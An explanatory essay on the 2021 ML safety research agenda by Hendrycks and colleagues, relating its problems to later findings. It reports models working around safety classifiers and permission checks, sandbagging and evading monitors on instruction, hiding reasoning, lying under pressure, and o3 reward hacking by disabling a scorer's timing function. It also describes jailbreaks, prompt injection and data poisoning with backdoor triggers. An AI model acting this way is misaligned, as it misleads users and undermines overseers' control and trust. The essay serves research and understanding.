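# Unsolved Problems in ML Safety: the 2021 research agenda and its four areas

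## What the paper is and how it sorts the problems

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) is a research agenda by Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt (then at UC Berkeley), Nicholas Carlini (then at Google) and John Schulman (then at OpenAI). It covers machine learning (ML), in which programs acquire their behaviour from data instead of from rules written by a programmer. The agenda sorts twelve open technical problems in making such programs safe into four areas: robustness (withstanding attackers and rare, extreme events), monitoring (detecting hazards, misuse and unexpected abilities), alignment (building models that represent human values and pursue them safely) and systemic safety (using ML to reduce dangers in a system's surroundings, such as cyberattacks and poor decisions by institutions).

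*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* has five public versions, the first dated 28 September 2021 and the last 16 June 2022. The fourth area was called "External Safety" in early versions and "Systemic Safety" in later ones.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose their material for an audience they expected to be mostly technical ML researchers. They define ML safety as ML research that aims to make the adoption of ML more beneficial, with emphasis on long-term risks and "long-tail" risks, which are rare events with extreme effects. They include only problems that are likely to worsen as systems become more capable or to get harder during the 2020s, and for each they suggest work that a researcher could begin within a few years. They consider policy and governance integral to safe deployment but leave both to others.

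### Why start early

The first argument is that the decisions that matter most for safety come at the beginning. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 1984 report on aircraft acquisition, which F. R. Frola and C. O. Miller wrote for the US Department of Defense, for the observation that about 75% of the most critical safety decisions occur early in development. They also cite a book by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. In *An Introduction to System Safety*, an article for NASA's ASK Magazine, Leveson (2013) writes that 70 to 90% of the design decisions that affect safety are made during concept development, requirements definition and architectural design. The two figures are similar, though the first counts only the most critical decisions and the second counts all that affect safety, and neither text explains how the decisions were counted.

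Both numbers also come from aerospace and defence, where designs are settled before anything flies. ML developers retrain and replace their models often, which presumably gives them more chances to change course, so 75% is better read as an analogy than as an estimate for ML. The reasoning behind the number applies to ML more easily. Engineers who design first and look for hazards afterwards have to add protective equipment, which Leveson describes as usually more expensive and less effective than removing the hazard. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of the Internet, which began as an academic tool with no thought of security and is still not secure after decades of patches. They add that a safety method needs years of scrutiny as well as expert review, citing Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem (that four colours are enough to keep neighbouring regions distinct on any map).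 The proof passed peer review and stood for years before someone found the flaw.

Hendrycks and colleagues think ML cannot simply borrow the safety practices of ordinary software. A programmer can read conventional code, find the faulty module and patch it. A learned model's behaviour depends on many numerical weights set by an optimisation procedure, with no modules to isolate, and short patches cannot make it free of errors. Developers test the model on particular cases, which does not show what it will do in others. Large models also acquire abilities that nobody planned. Safety methods for electromechanical hardware likewise did not carry over to software. Engineers had developed techniques such as fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to combinations of causes, for complex programmes like the Minuteman missile. Leveson finds many of these techniques no longer appropriate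 for software-heavy systems, and reports that attempts to keep using them have had only partial success.

The remaining argument concerns competition. Firms want low development costs and an early launch, and regulators tend to act only after a disaster. According to the paper, Boeing gave the 737 MAX unsafe design features to keep up with its rivals and put pressure on inspectors, and two crashes within five months killed 346 people. The example is slightly awkward for a research agenda, because aviation already had a deep body of safety engineering and Boeing cut corners anyway. Unsolved Problems in ML Safety argues that research makes safety cheaper. When methods are ready to use, a company gains less by skipping them, and regulators can set standards that are stricter but less intrusive. How much this helps depends on how much of the pressure comes from the cost of safety measures and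 how much from the race itself, and the paper gives no evidence on the split.

### From five problems to twelve

The agenda had a well-known predecessor. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out five problems, and two of the six authors, Schulman and Steinhardt, went on to co-write the 2021 paper. The 2016 subject was accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and a fictional office-cleaning robot served to illustrate them:

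- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quicker route.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: people cannot inspect every cleaning job in detail, so the robot has to learn from cheap and imperfect signals.
- Safe exploration: while trying out mopping strategies, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
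- Distributional shift: habits that worked in an office turn out to be dangerous on a factory floor.

Side effects and reward hacking reappear within alignment as "unintended consequences" and "proxy gaming". Distributional shift is split between two areas. Amodei and colleagues wanted a model that often performs well on unfamiliar data and can detect when it is performing badly. The 2021 scheme puts the first goal under robustness and the second under monitoring, as part of anomaly detection (flagging inputs or behaviour unlike anything a system was designed for) and calibration (how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right).

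*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* has no separate headings for scalable oversight and safe exploration, two of the five problems in the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. For scalable oversight, the 2016 paper proposed experiments in which an agent sees its reward on only a random 10% of its attempts and must still learn nearly as fast as if it saw them all. The 2021 paper mostly limits the topic to a suggestion, under proxy gaming, that future systems could verify statements that people cannot check in a reasonable time. Safe exploration, which the 2016 paper considered arguably the most studied of its five problems, is reduced to some advice under unintended consequences about teaching systems to obey constraints, act cautiously and prefer reversible actions.

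Hendrycks and colleagues do not explain either demotion, but the reason is probably that the typical system had changed. The 2016 paper emphasized reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error and an error can break something. The large models of 2021 learned mainly from fixed collections of text and images, where exploring does no damage. This change would explain the demotion of safe exploration, but it explains the demotion of oversight much less well, since judging a long technical answer takes a person at least as much effort as judging whether an office is clean.

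Unsolved Problems in ML Safety highlights two additions to the earlier agenda by Amodei and colleagues. One is emergent capabilities, abilities that appear as a model grows although nobody trained for them. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, picked up arithmetic this way. The other is the whole area of systemic safety. The paper also takes in security, abuse and transparency, which Amodei and colleagues had listed as related topics outside their five problems. It puts attackers under robustness, and puts misuse and the inspection of models for hidden behaviour under monitoring. Neither paper includes privacy, fairness or policy among its problems.

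### Risk as a product

Amodei and colleagues sorted problems by the point at which the design process went wrong: a bad objective, an objective too costly to check often, or trouble during learning. That rule has no natural place for a hacker or for a general who misreads a crisis. The 2021 authors use a different one, which they spell out in a footnote to their appendix. A hazard is anything with the potential to cause harm, and

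risk = prevalence of the hazard × exposure to it × harm it does on contact.

Each area reduces one factor in the product. Robustness makes a system less vulnerable, so contact with a hazard does less harm. Monitoring reduces exposure, because operators can avoid the hazards they see. Alignment makes the model itself less hazardous, and systemic safety deals with hazards in its surroundings.

The footnote illustrates this with a wet floor. A fan that dries the floor faster represents systemic safety, people who heed a warning sign represent monitoring, and the sturdiness of young adults compared with the elderly represents robustness. The example includes nothing for alignment, though a cleaning machine that leaves no water behind could represent it.

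To illustrate the product with invented numbers, suppose the floor is wet for 20% of the day, 50 people cross it daily at evenly spread times, and 1 in 100 of those who cross while it is wet gets hurt. The expected number of injuries is 0.2 × 50 × 0.01 = 0.1 a day, or one every ten days. If a fan halves the wet time and a sign halves the crossings, the number falls to 0.1 × 25 × 0.01 = 0.025 a day, or one every forty days. Each measure alone would halve the risk, and together they cut it by three quarters without either having to work perfectly. This assumes that the factors are independent. If the fan makes people more likely to ignore the sign, some of the gain is lost.

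Nobody supplies such numbers for ML systems, and Hendrycks and colleagues offer the formula only as a way to think about which part of a risk a given piece of work is meant to reduce. In the appendix, they also check the twelve problems against five kinds of hazard: known unknowns, unknown unknowns, emergence, long tails, and adversaries and deception. Anomaly detection is the only problem they credit with helping against all five.

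### Layers of defence

A "Swiss cheese" diagram near the end of the paper follows the same reasoning. Each slice is a line of safety research, its holes are the failures it lets through, and a hazard causes harm only if it passes through a hole in every slice. Unsolved Problems in ML Safety uses the diagram to argue that no area can prevent harm alone. A model with well-chosen goals could still misapply them in a situation unlike any in its training. An attacker could fool it or break into the ordinary software it runs on, and people would still have to watch for misuse and unexpected abilities.

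The layers give less protection if they share weaknesses. Suppose four layers each stop nine hazards in ten (again, invented figures). If they fail independently, one hazard in 10,000 gets through, but if every hazard that gets past one layer gets past the others too, one in ten does. Amodei and colleagues raised this worry in 2016 about a smaller case, in which several reward functions are combined to make them harder for an agent to game. Some bad behaviour might still score well on all of them. The worry seems at least as serious when the model and the detectors watching it are all neural networks, which may share blind spots.

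Leveson's work suggests a further limit, since she treats safety as a property of the whole system and describes accidents in which every component met its specification. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander through an interaction between the sensors on its landing legs and the software that shut down its descent engines. A row of separate slices can't represent that kind of failure. Hendrycks and colleagues call the picture highly simplified and stress that the four areas depend on one another.

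### The twelve problems, rated

The appendix also rates each problem from one to three on importance, neglectedness and tractability, so that researchers can better judge where one more person's work would help most.

| Area | Problem | In brief | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Black swans and tail risks | Withstanding rare, extreme events | 2 | 2 | 2 |
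| Robustness | Adversarial robustness | Withstanding deliberate attacks | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Monitoring | Anomaly detection | Flagging the unfamiliar | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Monitoring | Representative outputs | Calibrated confidence, honest answers | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Monitoring | Hidden model functionality | Finding planted behaviour and unexpected abilities | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Alignment | Value learning | Modelling values that are hard to measure | 3 | 2 | 2 |
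| Alignment | Translating values to action | Acting on those values | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Alignment | Proxy gaming | Preventing high scores that miss the real goal | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Alignment | Value clarification | Working out what the goals should be | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Alignment | Unintended consequences | Avoiding harm that nobody intended | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Systemic safety | ML for cybersecurity | Defending software with ML | 2 | 3 | 3 |
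| Systemic safety | Informed decision making | Forecasts and advice for institutions | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The scales run as follows.

- Importance: at 1, progress reduces the risk of catastrophes; at 2, it directly reduces risks from potential permanent catastrophes; at 3, it does so for the more plausible of these.
- Neglectedness: at 1, the problem is among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences; at 2, it gets some attention there, or problems close to it get plenty; at 3, those conferences consistently publish few papers on it.
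- Tractability: at 1, even a large effort would probably achieve little for now, because the concepts are missing or the work needs far more advanced ML; at 2, researchers can expect steady progress; at 3, a large effort would pay off well and there are obvious easy gains.

Monitoring is the only area in which every problem gets the top mark for importance. Adversarial robustness is the only problem with the bottom mark for neglectedness, though "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" notes that robustness to unforeseen kinds of attack had received fairly little study. Value clarification and unintended consequences are the least attractive problems for a newcomer because they offer few papers to build on and little prospect of quick results.

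These are the judgements of four researchers, who give no survey or count of papers to support them and call the table a rough sketch and a snapshot. They warn against reading it as a plan for the whole field, because the ratings apply to the next researcher to join. If everyone followed them at once, the neglected problems would soon be overcrowded.

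## Robustness and monitoring: withstanding and detecting hazards

Five of the twelve problems fall under robustness and monitoring. The 2021 text often focuses on image classifiers and self-driving cars, while most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from language models, so it is not always clear how much of the older research still applies.

### Rare events and competent errors

In the 2010 Flash Crash, automated trading programs overreacted to odd market movements, then reacted to each other, and wiped out about a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes. Hendrycks and colleagues use the crash as an example of a "Black Swan", an extreme event outside a system's earlier experience, which the programs both caused and failed to handle.

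Unsolved Problems in ML Safety uses stop signs as an everyday example. A self-driving car has to stop at a sign that is tilted, partly covered or displayed on an LED panel. It should ignore one that a traffic officer is holding upside down, or one on a shirt, an open gate or a raised toll-booth arm. Each case is rare, but there are a great many of them, and by 2021 petabytes of driving data had not made cars handle them reliably. If a scene turned up once in 10 million kilometres (an invented figure), a fleet that recorded 100 million kilometres would have ten examples to learn from.

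Systems would need to outperform people, since whole societies coped badly with the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore asked for tests that push systems until they fail, including simulated events that people also find hard, and environments where a system's outputs change what happens next. They also wanted models that keep adapting after release, though an attacker can feed bad data to a model that is still learning.

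A different kind of failure is the "competent error", in which a system carries out a task skillfully but gets the wrong result. For example, a digital assistant might search for a flight, fill in the forms and pay by credit card correctly, but book a flight to the wrong destination. A test of whether the assistant can book flights would not catch this.

AI agents now provide real cases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes rare occasions during internal use when the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. Sometimes it overstated what the user had authorised. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own, which fits the flight example fairly well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra drew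 roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Ordinary coding tasks presumably include few of the freak situations that Hendrycks and colleagues worried about, so the result is better evidence about competent errors than about Black Swans.

### Deliberate attacks

Research on adversarial robustness grew up around one well-defined problem. Let *f* be a model, *x* an input such as a photograph, *y* the correct label and *L* the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for a change *δ* that achieves

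maximum of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), subject to ‖*δ*‖ₚ ≤ *ε*.

‖*δ*‖ₚ measures the size of the change, and *ε* is the largest size allowed. The attacker can typically alter each pixel by at most 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. The limit ensures that the picture still shows the same thing. Without it, an attacker could replace a cat with a dog, and "dog" would be the correct answer. Defenders often use adversarial training, in which they compute damaging changes to the training images and teach the model to classify the altered images correctly.

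Hendrycks and colleagues thought researchers focused too much on this version. A malicious program only has to get past the detector and need not resemble harmless software. Someone evading a copyright filter can rotate the image. The agenda therefore called for work on attacks that people can see and attacks whose form the defender does not know in advance. It also pointed to assumptions that favour the defender, such as that a car has several cameras whose images must agree.

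Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the agenda, returned to the subject with three colleagues in *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They judge that even the small-change problem remains largely unsolved after a decade, and argue that language models have made matters worse. One of their cases is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce harmful material despite its safeguards. "Harmful" has no formal definition, and no natural limit on the prompt corresponds to *ε*. Text also comes in discrete pieces, so an attacker cannot change a word by a tiny amount, and automated searches perform little better than random search. Human experts still find the strongest attacks. To score the results, researchers often rely on another language model, which makes mistakes. Companies also update their models without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce.

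These differences limit how far the image research transfers. Mathematical guarantees for image classifiers assume that attacks are bounded, and attacks on language models have no obvious bound. Rando and colleagues discuss the argument that jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because some outputs are unacceptable whatever the prompt, whereas the label "guacamole" is right for some pictures and wrong for others. They answer that a user can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. They also note that researchers used a network's internal activity to detect adversarial images until new attacks defeated the detectors, and that similar methods for language models have already shown weaknesses. This evidence suggests that image research has so far been better at warning of problems in language models than at providing defences for them.

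Carlini's two papers are in some tension. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* encouraged researchers to look beyond the bounded problem, and by 2025 they had done so. Rando and colleagues now recommend narrow, formal problems to anyone seeking scientific understanding, because progress on broad problems is so hard to measure. The 2021 agenda had acknowledged that simplified problems help drive progress, so this is more a change of emphasis than a reversal.

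Developers still report large gains. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra against an automated attacker, and the share of these injections that the model withstood rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. In separate jailbreak tests, half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, which partly meets the agenda's goal of testing models against unforeseen attacks.

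A low average failure rate is less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds would be 98% at the old rate and 19% at the new one. With 1,000 attempts, the chance at the new rate would be 88%. Rando and colleagues argue more generally that developers may be reducing average failures while barely improving the worst case. OpenAI also ran tests that count the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt in a series, and found an improvement there too, so attacks have probably become harder without becoming impossible.

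### Anomalies and false alarms

Nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers have relatively few catastrophes despite their dangers, partly because their operators watch for early signs of trouble. Hendrycks and colleagues expected similar organisations to run powerful ML systems, and wanted anomaly detectors to warn the staff. Detectors should also catch misuse, since people with bad intentions have a reason to try new methods.

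Detectors are useful only if people act on their warnings, and staff who receive too many false alarms start to ignore them. Even an accurate detector can cause this alarm fatigue. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 queries, of which 100 are misuse. A detector that catches 99% of the misuse and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless queries would produce 99 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones.

| | Misuse | Harmless | Total |
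|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |

Fewer than one alert in a hundred is genuine, and catching the last case of misuse would barely change that. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would make about half the alerts genuine. Rechecking every alert with a second detector as accurate as the original would have about the same effect, leaving 98 true alerts and 100 false ones, but only if the two detectors' mistakes are independent.

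The invented rate of 100 in a million, or 0.01%, is plausible. Anthropic found the workarounds described above in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, although that figure covers only what the monitoring caught. For cybersecurity requests, the company chose to tolerate false alarms, which stop users' work, so Fable 5.1's classifiers block some harmless or borderline uses. They do so less often than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's.

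OpenAI monitors all tool-using work by GPT-6 Astra for misbehaviour, which takes significant computing power. Inside the company, the monitoring system pages staff who can stop a job. This is close to what "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" proposed for operators of dangerous systems. The paper also called for detectors that explain where an anomaly came from and distinguish hazards from nuisances, which would help anyone who has to review 10,098 alerts.

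Detecting new hazards is technically difficult because a detector learns its features from familiar data, and those features may not register something new. In 2021, detectors for large images could not reliably flag even random noise if they had not seen it before. Monitors that read a language model's written reasoning have more information, but they depend on that reasoning being an accurate record of what the model is doing.

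### Calibration and honesty

In the agenda, "representative outputs" refers to how well a model's answers reflect what it knows. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted models to be calibrated so that human supervisors would know when to overrule them. When a calibrated model forecasts a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time. Models were often overconfident, and calibration was hardest on data unlike their training data. The researchers also hoped models would express calibrated confidence in free-form text and make conditional forecasts, such as a 60% chance if some other event happens and 25% if it does not.

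A model with a good sense of its limits should decline some questions. If a right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point and declining scores zero, answering with probability *p* of being right gains *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points on average, so the model should answer only when *p* exceeds one half. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more right and more wrong answers. Its net accuracy was slightly lower, within the margin of error. If net accuracy weighs right and wrong answers equally, the additional answers were wrong about as often as they were right.

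Honesty differs from both calibration and truthfulness. A truthful answer matches the facts, while an honest one matches what the speaker believes. Someone who sincerely repeats a wrong date is honest but not truthful. Benchmarks that score factual answers reward models for knowing more, so a better score does not show that a model would not deceive people.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, set out to measure honesty on its own. The team came from the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, and the data company Scale AI. It wrote 1,500 test cases, each built around a checkable proposition such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The test of each case has three steps:

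1. The model receives a prompt that gives it a reason to state something false, for instance a role in which the truth is inconvenient.
2. The model answers neutral questions about the same fact. The main question comes three times, and for yes-or-no propositions two related questions check that the answers fit together. A consistent answer counts as the model's belief.
3. Another language model extracts the claim from each answer, and a program compares the two claims. If they differ, the case counts as a lie.

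The researchers tested 30 models. Among those with published lie rates, Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. No model shown was clearly honest in more than 46% of cases. Many of the remaining answers were evasive or came from models with no consistent belief. A manual check of 150 examples matched the automated verdict 86.4% of the time. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its answers matched their labels in 83.6% of cases.

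Models trained with more compute were not more honest. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. The negative correlation may partly reflect the scoring, since Ren and colleagues do not count a case as a lie when the model has no consistent belief, and smaller models are inconsistent more often. In an online post about *The MASK Benchmark*, the team is confident only that honesty does not improve with scale, not that it gets worse.

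The same scoring rule affects more recent results. The honesty score is 100% minus the lie rate, so a model that dodged every question would score 100%. By September 2025, the best score on Scale AI's *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 private cases, was 96.13%. Scale AI says evasive answers and missing beliefs make up roughly 25 to 35% of cases across models. If the top model falls within that range, it was openly honest in about 61 to 71% of cases, which would still be well above the 46% of March 2025.

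Some of the prompts also directly ask for a false statement. Scale AI counts 15 to 25% of the prompts in most categories as direct requests, and about half in the disinformation category. For these prompts, the benchmark measures whether a model will write falsehoods on request, which matters for misuse but is not quite the same as deceiving the person making the request.

High scores have not always lasted in later models either. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of Anthropic's April 2026 results, gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, against 90.3% and 89.1% for two slightly earlier models that had regressed. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to assert something false when it judged the harm to be low.

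### Backdoors and poisoned data

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a face-recognition lock that works normally except that it admits anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. The attacker can edit the model directly or "poison" its training data, for instance by uploading doctored images or code to sites that developers scrape. Many products build on a few large models, so a backdoor in one model could spread widely.

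Adding clean training data does little to protect a model from poisoned documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens (fragments of text). The number of poisoned documents needed for an attack hardly changed, although a fixed number makes up a share 43 times smaller in the largest dataset than in the smallest. Larger training sets therefore don't make poisoning harder, and documents scraped from the web give attackers more places to hide. The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model.

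Clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

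They suggest a simple regression model as an explanation. Write the tendency to answer in German as

*a* × (number task) + *b* × (the name Michael),

where each bracket is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. Every poisoned example has both features, so any *a* and *b* that add up to 1 fit the data equally well, and training tends to put the weight on the task. The clean examples show the task without Michael and without German. They push *a* towards 0 and *b* towards 1. A request for a short story involves no number task, so only *b* matters, and the backdoor becomes visible.

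An auditor who trains a test model on the suspicious files alone could therefore conclude that they are harmless. The experiments used fairly small models, and the effect has exceptions. With 100,000 poisoned examples, one model learned to answer in German without any clean data. The effect does not seem limited to language models, however. Clarke and colleagues poisoned a small classifier of handwritten digits so that a white patch would trigger a mistake. Adding clean digits raised the rate at which the patch caused that mistake from 9.8% to 60.5%.

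Unsolved Problems in ML Safety also proposed using planted backdoors to test detectors, with one side hiding flaws in models and the other trying to find them. The Trojan Detection Challenge later adopted this format. However, a planted flaw may look nothing like deception that develops by itself. An attacker picks a neat trigger and a fixed response, and a detector could learn to spot that neatness. The best defense of the method is that detectors have to be tested on cases with known answers, and if one misses planted flaws, there is little reason to think it can find natural ones.

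Clarke and colleagues also trained a model on examples of gaming a grading rule, under a prompt that asked for this behaviour. With clean data mixed in, the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 6.7% to 15.7% under that prompt and stayed about the same under a normal one. The training examples contained no broader misconduct, which makes this case more natural than a jewellery trigger, though the researchers still chose the data and the prompt.

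### Unplanned abilities and models that recognise tests

Developers do not always know what a model can do when they release it. Users of one image system found that its pictures improved markedly when they added "generated by Unreal Engine" to the request. Hendrycks and colleagues asked large research groups to scan their models for abilities that could do harm, and ideally to predict such abilities from the models' weights.

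The scanning, at least, has become routine at the leading companies. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. This means that, with suitable tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI responded by tightening isolation and monitoring, including for its own staff's use of the model.

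Such a scan relies on the model showing what it can do. As a warning, the agenda cites an artificial life experiment by Charles Ofria, in which digital organisms evolved to detect when a monitor was examining them. They "played dead" during the examination, then behaved differently once it ended. This didn't require any intent, because the organisms that happened to stay quiet during the check survived it.

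Models in 2026 have some of the abilities this would take. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on a test and avoid detection, it succeeded, and it also got past the company's monitors in some sabotage tasks. It was also better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information there. The AI news site Transformer reported that the model seemed more likely to hide such information when it suspected someone was watching. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at completing covert side tasks, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

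The comparison with Ofria's organisms only partly holds. The organisms evaded the monitor without instructions, whereas most of OpenAI's evidence comes from tests in which the model was told to evade. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 in ordinary use found no deliberate underperformance or long-running deception. This is somewhat reassuring, but the finding would be the same if the model successfully hid such behavior.

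A model can recognise a test without cheating on it. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a web summary of Anthropic's findings, Claude Mythos Preview commented on being tested about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributes the increase more to additional refusals and different wording than to a large change in how the model reasons about tests. OpenAI still lists test recognition as a limit on its own alignment results, because good behaviour in a test the model recognises is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. OpenAI also calls for auditing methods that do not depend on the model's written reasoning.

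## Alignment and systemic safety: goals and surroundings

The alignment problems concern a system's goal, which robustness and monitoring mostly take as given. The goal can go wrong at five points: when developers try to capture what people value, when a system acts on what it has learned, when it optimises a flawed measure, when moral questions change, and when a reasonable aim has unintended bad results. Hendrycks and colleagues add that solving all five would still leave a social problem, because the companies that choose the goals do not always act in the public interest.

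### Learning what people value

Systems tend to optimise clicks and watch time because these are easier to measure than happiness, good judgement and autonomy, which are hard even to define. Value learning aims for better measures. The agenda suggested modelling how pleasant people find different experiences, optimising recommender systems for wellbeing instead of engagement, and training models to recognise whether a moral question is clear-cut or disputed.

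In a 2022 follow-up post, Hendrycks and a co-author distinguished lasting values, such as friendship and knowledge, from "task preferences", such as which of two summaries a person likes better. They favoured modelling the lasting values, arguing that preferences about summaries may matter little in a very different world and that, since people prefer smarter models, training on their preferences also makes models more capable. The post also lists objections, including that ethics is too unsettled to hand to a machine.

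Developers still rely heavily on task preferences. They train a reward model, a network that scores answers roughly as human raters would, and then train the main model to get high scores. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one good and one that exploits a possible weakness. The models' average rates of scoring the good answer higher ranged from 67.53% to 84.07%, where guessing would give 50%.

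Every model had at least one weak category, and several did worse than guessing on particular attacks. On "hedge stripping", which presumably removes the qualifications from a careful answer, a small model from the GRM family preferred the good answer in only 21.43% of pairs. It seems to have learned people's preference for confident answers but not their preference for accurate ones. Size alone did not help, since a 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones in most categories.

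### Turning values into action

A system can know what people value and still act badly. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to sociopaths, who may understand morality without being moved by it. Some values are also hard to optimise. Short-term and long-term wellbeing often conflict, so a system that improves its behaviour in small steps may settle for quick pleasures. Developers could instead judge it by its long-term effects, but each test would then take years. People also get used to improvements in their lives, which can cancel out the benefit.

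Subgoals, which the agenda calls "intrasystem goals", cause further trouble. A large task has to be split into parts, and whoever handles a part may pursue it at the expense of the whole. Something similar can happen inside a single model. *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, a review by an engineer from the oil and gas industry, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the upper right.

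The reward in this experiment was always correct, but the mouse learned a different goal that happened to earn the same reward. A better reward would therefore not have fixed the problem, though more varied mazes might have. The 2022 post omitted intrasystem goals from its main list because research on delegating subgoals to agents would need more capable systems. Companies now run large numbers of agents together, so that reason has presumably weakened.

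### Proxy gaming

Proxy gaming means scoring well on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal, while failing the goal itself. Researchers also call it reward hacking or specification gaming. According to one story, a governor of Delhi wanted fewer snakes and used the number of dead cobras as a proxy, paying a bounty for each one. People began breeding cobras to collect the bounty.

In the agenda's example from ML, an agent trained by trial and error to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners got a high score without finishing the race. It went the wrong way, caught fire and collided with other boats.

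Hendrycks and colleagues treat proxy gaming largely as a robustness problem. Suppose a learned reward for an answer *y* is

*R*′(*y*) = *R*(*y*) + *e*(*y*),

where *R* is the answer's true value and *e* is the reward model's error. An optimiser that looks for the highest *R*′ will favour good answers, but it will also favour answers whose value the reward model overestimates. This resembles an attack on an image classifier, in which the attacker searches for inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

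Searching through more answers makes the problem worse, even if the reward model's accuracy stays the same. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is worthless but gets the highest possible score. If a system generates 10 independent answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that the 10 include such an answer is about 1%. With 1,000 answers the chance is 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%.

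Defending a learned reward against an optimiser is harder than defending against the standard image attack, because the image attacker may change each picture only slightly and an optimiser usually has no such limit. The agenda recommends making learned rewards robust to attack, testing them regularly for loopholes, and using monitors to catch models that win human approval by deception.

This account fits reward models well, and the weak categories in *HARVE* are the kind of error an optimiser could exploit. It fits the boat race less well, because the agent correctly maximised the game's score, which was a poor measure of racing rather than a learned estimate with errors.

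The 2022 post dropped proxy gaming from the main list, although the agenda had given it the top mark for importance. Hendrycks and his co-author wrote that it was "not clearly an area in its own right". They thought it looked like adversarial robustness, anomaly detection and the detection of unexpected abilities, applied to systems that make a series of decisions, but said a distinct area might emerge later.

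#### Cheating by frontier models

Three years later, in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the independent evaluator METR reported many cases in which models cheated on its tests. In one case, OpenAI's o3 model was asked to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Instead, its code found and returned the answer that the scoring system had already calculated, and disabled a function that the scorer needed to measure the running time.

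METR found cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which is roughly 30% of runs or more. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every run. METR suggests the rate may have been higher on RE-Bench because models could see the whole scoring function, though those tasks may also have been harder.

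Unlike the boat-racing agent, which had no concept of what a race was for, o3 could often identify what its users wanted. After it had planned the graphics-chip shortcut, METR asked ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" each time. On another task, telling it not to cheat made almost no difference. It still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts when METR presented the work as research with real-world consequences, although the scenario was somewhat contrived. METR offered human testers money for high scores and knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way, though people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

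A more robust scorer would have left o3 fewer loopholes, but it would not have changed o3's tendency to use them, which none of the three areas in the 2022 post addresses directly.

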